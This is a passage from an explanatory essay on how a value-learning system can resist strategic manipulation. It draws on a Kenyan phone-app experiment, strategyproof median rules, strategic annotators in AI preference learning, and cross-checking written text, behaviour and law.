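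In some weeks, the participants' payment didn't depend on how they used their phones, so the researchers could observe their normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid them for changing one thing, for instance 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each call they received. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. By their estimates, the same payment per item changed the number of texts people sent about 14 times as much as the number of calls they made. People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, and those near the top of the range found it twice as easy as those near the bottom.

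Finally, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed, for example, that they were high earners. Some guesses came from a standard prediction rule, which assumed people would behave as usual. Others came from a "strategy-robust" rule, whose weights accounted for how people were predicted to respond, given the estimated costs.

The standard rule for income raised a person's payment by 0.63 cents for each call she made, lowered it by 0.40 cents for each text she sent, and raised it by 0.07 cents for each text she received. The robust rule added almost as much for each call, 0.54 cents, but took off only 0.11 cents for each text sent and added nothing for texts received. It also took off 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, because evening texts were somewhat harder to manipulate.

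Björkegren and colleagues (2026) told one group only what the app was trying to guess. The other group also saw the formula in plain language and could move sliders to see what different behaviour would earn (online appendix). The table gives the typical error in dollars, which is the difference between what a person was paid and what they should have been paid given their true characteristics, averaged across everything the app tried to guess.

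| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people knew the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). The improvement for income alone, from $3.68 to $3.48, could easily have been due to chance. Compared with keeping the standard rule secret, disclosing its formula raised the error by 23%, while switching to the robust rule and disclosing that formula raised it by 9.3%. The 2020 version put these increases at 23% and about 8%, and the 2023 version at 17% and 6%. The disclosed robust rule had the lower error each time, but the exact figures depend on the analysis.

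The experiment also shows why companies like to keep their rules secret. When people knew only what the app was guessing, about 61% of the measured changes in behaviour went in the direction the formula penalised. When they could see the formula, about 75% went in the direction it rewarded. But secrecy is weak protection against someone with time and 30 SIM cards. A company can retrain a leaked rule, but retraining may not produce a stable one. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, the retrained rule kept switching between two bad versions, with squared errors of roughly 4,200 and 1,500 at first, while the robust rule's error was about 7. They chose that case to show how much harm manipulation can do, so it isn't typical.

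The app estimated income, a fact the researchers could check against questionnaire answers they already had. The town would need something similar, such as a survey of randomly chosen residents, to find out how far people's posts depart from their real wishes. It would also need to know how easily each interested party can change its posts, and companies would be unlikely to volunteer for an experiment to measure that. The participants in Kenya were individuals with about $10 at stake, so they may be a poor guide to what a firm with a marketing department would do. Their phone use also explained only about 3% of the variation in income to begin with.

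A cheaper way to estimate the costs is to ask people how easy each behaviour would be to change. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers. The participants' guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule built on the guesses predicted income substantially better than the standard rule did, but predicted intelligence slightly worse.

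### Rules under which exaggeration gains nothing

Under a strategyproof rule, no one can gain by lying, so nobody has to estimate how much effort or money a lie would take. The median is strategyproof when people choose a point on a single scale and each prefers results closer to her own favourite. Someone who wants more traffic than the median gains nothing by claiming to want even more, because the median stays the same. She could change it only by claiming to want less than the median, which would move it further from what she wants. The same is true in reverse for people who want less traffic.

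Most questions about values involve more than one scale. People often care about how the results on different scales fit together, so if the learner takes a separate median for each, they can gain by misreporting what they want. Suppose a shopkeeper wants a traffic level of 8 and a parking level of 8. She most wants to avoid traffic without parking, because drivers who can't stop will fill the street without buying anything. Two other people want traffic levels of 3 and 9, and parking levels of 2 and 4. If she is honest, the medians are 8 for traffic and 4 for parking, which is the mismatch she fears. If she claims to want a traffic level of 4, both medians are 4 and she is better off, but the learner wrongly records that she wants a fairly quiet street.

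Taking the median on each scale separately remains strategyproof if each person's preference on one scale doesn't depend on the result on the others. Gibbard's theorem rules out a general solution, so a designer has to limit which preferences people can have, accept some manipulation, or accept worse results.

Kleine Buening and colleagues showed in 2025 how much damage one strategic annotator can do. They also proved that any strategyproof method of learning from several annotators must, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best available policy, where k is the number of annotators. For example, a model with ten annotators could obey only one, chosen in advance. She would have no reason to lie, but the model might choose an answer that pleases her completely and the others not at all, when a different answer would have pleased all ten almost as much.

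They propose a compromise that estimates each annotator's values separately and then combines them with a cautious form of the median. It is only approximately strategyproof, so an annotator may still gain by exaggerating slightly. But its results approach the best possible as the numbers of annotators and judgements grow, provided that the data cover enough of what the model might do. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to results with many annotators, as long as nobody adds fake ones.

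The median also leaves out how strongly people feel. Suppose six people slightly prefer a night-delivery level of 6, while five who can't sleep want a level of 2. The median is 6. A learner that gave more weight to stronger feelings might do better, but once people knew this, all eleven would have a reason to say they felt strongly. A rule that protects the learner from exaggeration can therefore also prevent it from learning how much people care.

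### Checking text, behaviour and law against each other

Frankel and Kartik suggest that a designer with several kinds of data should rely more on those that are harder to manipulate. A learner could apply this by comparing what people write with what they do and with their laws. If all three are consistent, it seems less likely that somebody has planted the evidence.

How much less likely depends on whether one sponsor could have produced all three. In the endorsement example, a sponsored plan was certain to get its 100 endorsements, and one plan in ten had a sponsor. Now suppose three signals (letters, changes in how people travel, and court rulings) have the same probabilities.

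| Evidence | Odds that the plan is popular |
|---|---|
| One signal, no sponsor possible | 100 to 1 |
| One signal, sponsor possible | 5 to 1 |
| Three signals, each with its own possible sponsor | 146 to 1 |
| Three signals, one possible sponsor for all of them | 2 to 1 |

If each signal would need a separate sponsor, three together are very strong evidence. If a single sponsor could supply all three, they are weaker evidence than one signal alone. A popular plan gets each signal only half the time, so it gets all three without help only one time in eight, whereas a sponsor supplies them every time. Perfect agreement is then a reason for suspicion. (In practice, a popular plan that gets one signal is probably more likely to get the others, which would make their agreement less suspicious.)

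The three kinds of evidence are often not fully independent, because one actor can influence all of them. A large delivery company can pay for posts, send out more vans and settle the lawsuits it expects to lose. A government that controls the newspapers and the courts can also punish people for how they behave in public, so text, behaviour and law may all suggest that its citizens are content. Cross-checking works better against someone who can influence only one kind of evidence, such as a firm that generates reviews but has no customers or lawyers.

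It also matters how the learner combines its sources of evidence. Suppose it would cost a company $1,000 to distort the text, $10,000 to distort behaviour and $500,000 to distort the law. If the learner averages the three, the company can shift the result by distorting only the text. If the learner accepts a conclusion only when all three sources support it, getting a false one accepted costs $511,000, but the company can block a true one for $1,000 by distorting the text. Requiring support from any two of the three raises the cost of blocking a true conclusion to $11,000, but lowers the cost of getting a false one accepted to the same amount. The best rule depends on whether accepting a false conclusion would be worse than missing a true one.

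Even without manipulation, the three kinds of evidence will often disagree. Residents may write that they want less traffic, drive to work every day, and live under a planning law that requires every new shop to have a car park. All three could be genuine. The residents may drive because the last bus leaves at six, or because one person giving up her car makes no difference to the traffic, and the law may date from a time when hardly anyone objected to cars. The learner could learn something different about what the residents want from each kind of evidence. If it instead assumed that somebody had planted whichever one disagreed with the other two, it would discard what the residents wrote and conclude that they like traffic.

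Mistakes of this kind would do the most harm to people who can't act on their wishes or had no say in the law, because what they write is especially likely to differ from the other evidence. Disagreement is therefore a better reason to investigate evidence than to delete it. The learner could start by checking when the disagreement began. A campaign is an unlikely explanation if people have complained about traffic and driven to work for 20 years. It is much more likely if the complaints stopped in the month the delivery company hired a publicist, while people kept driving as before.
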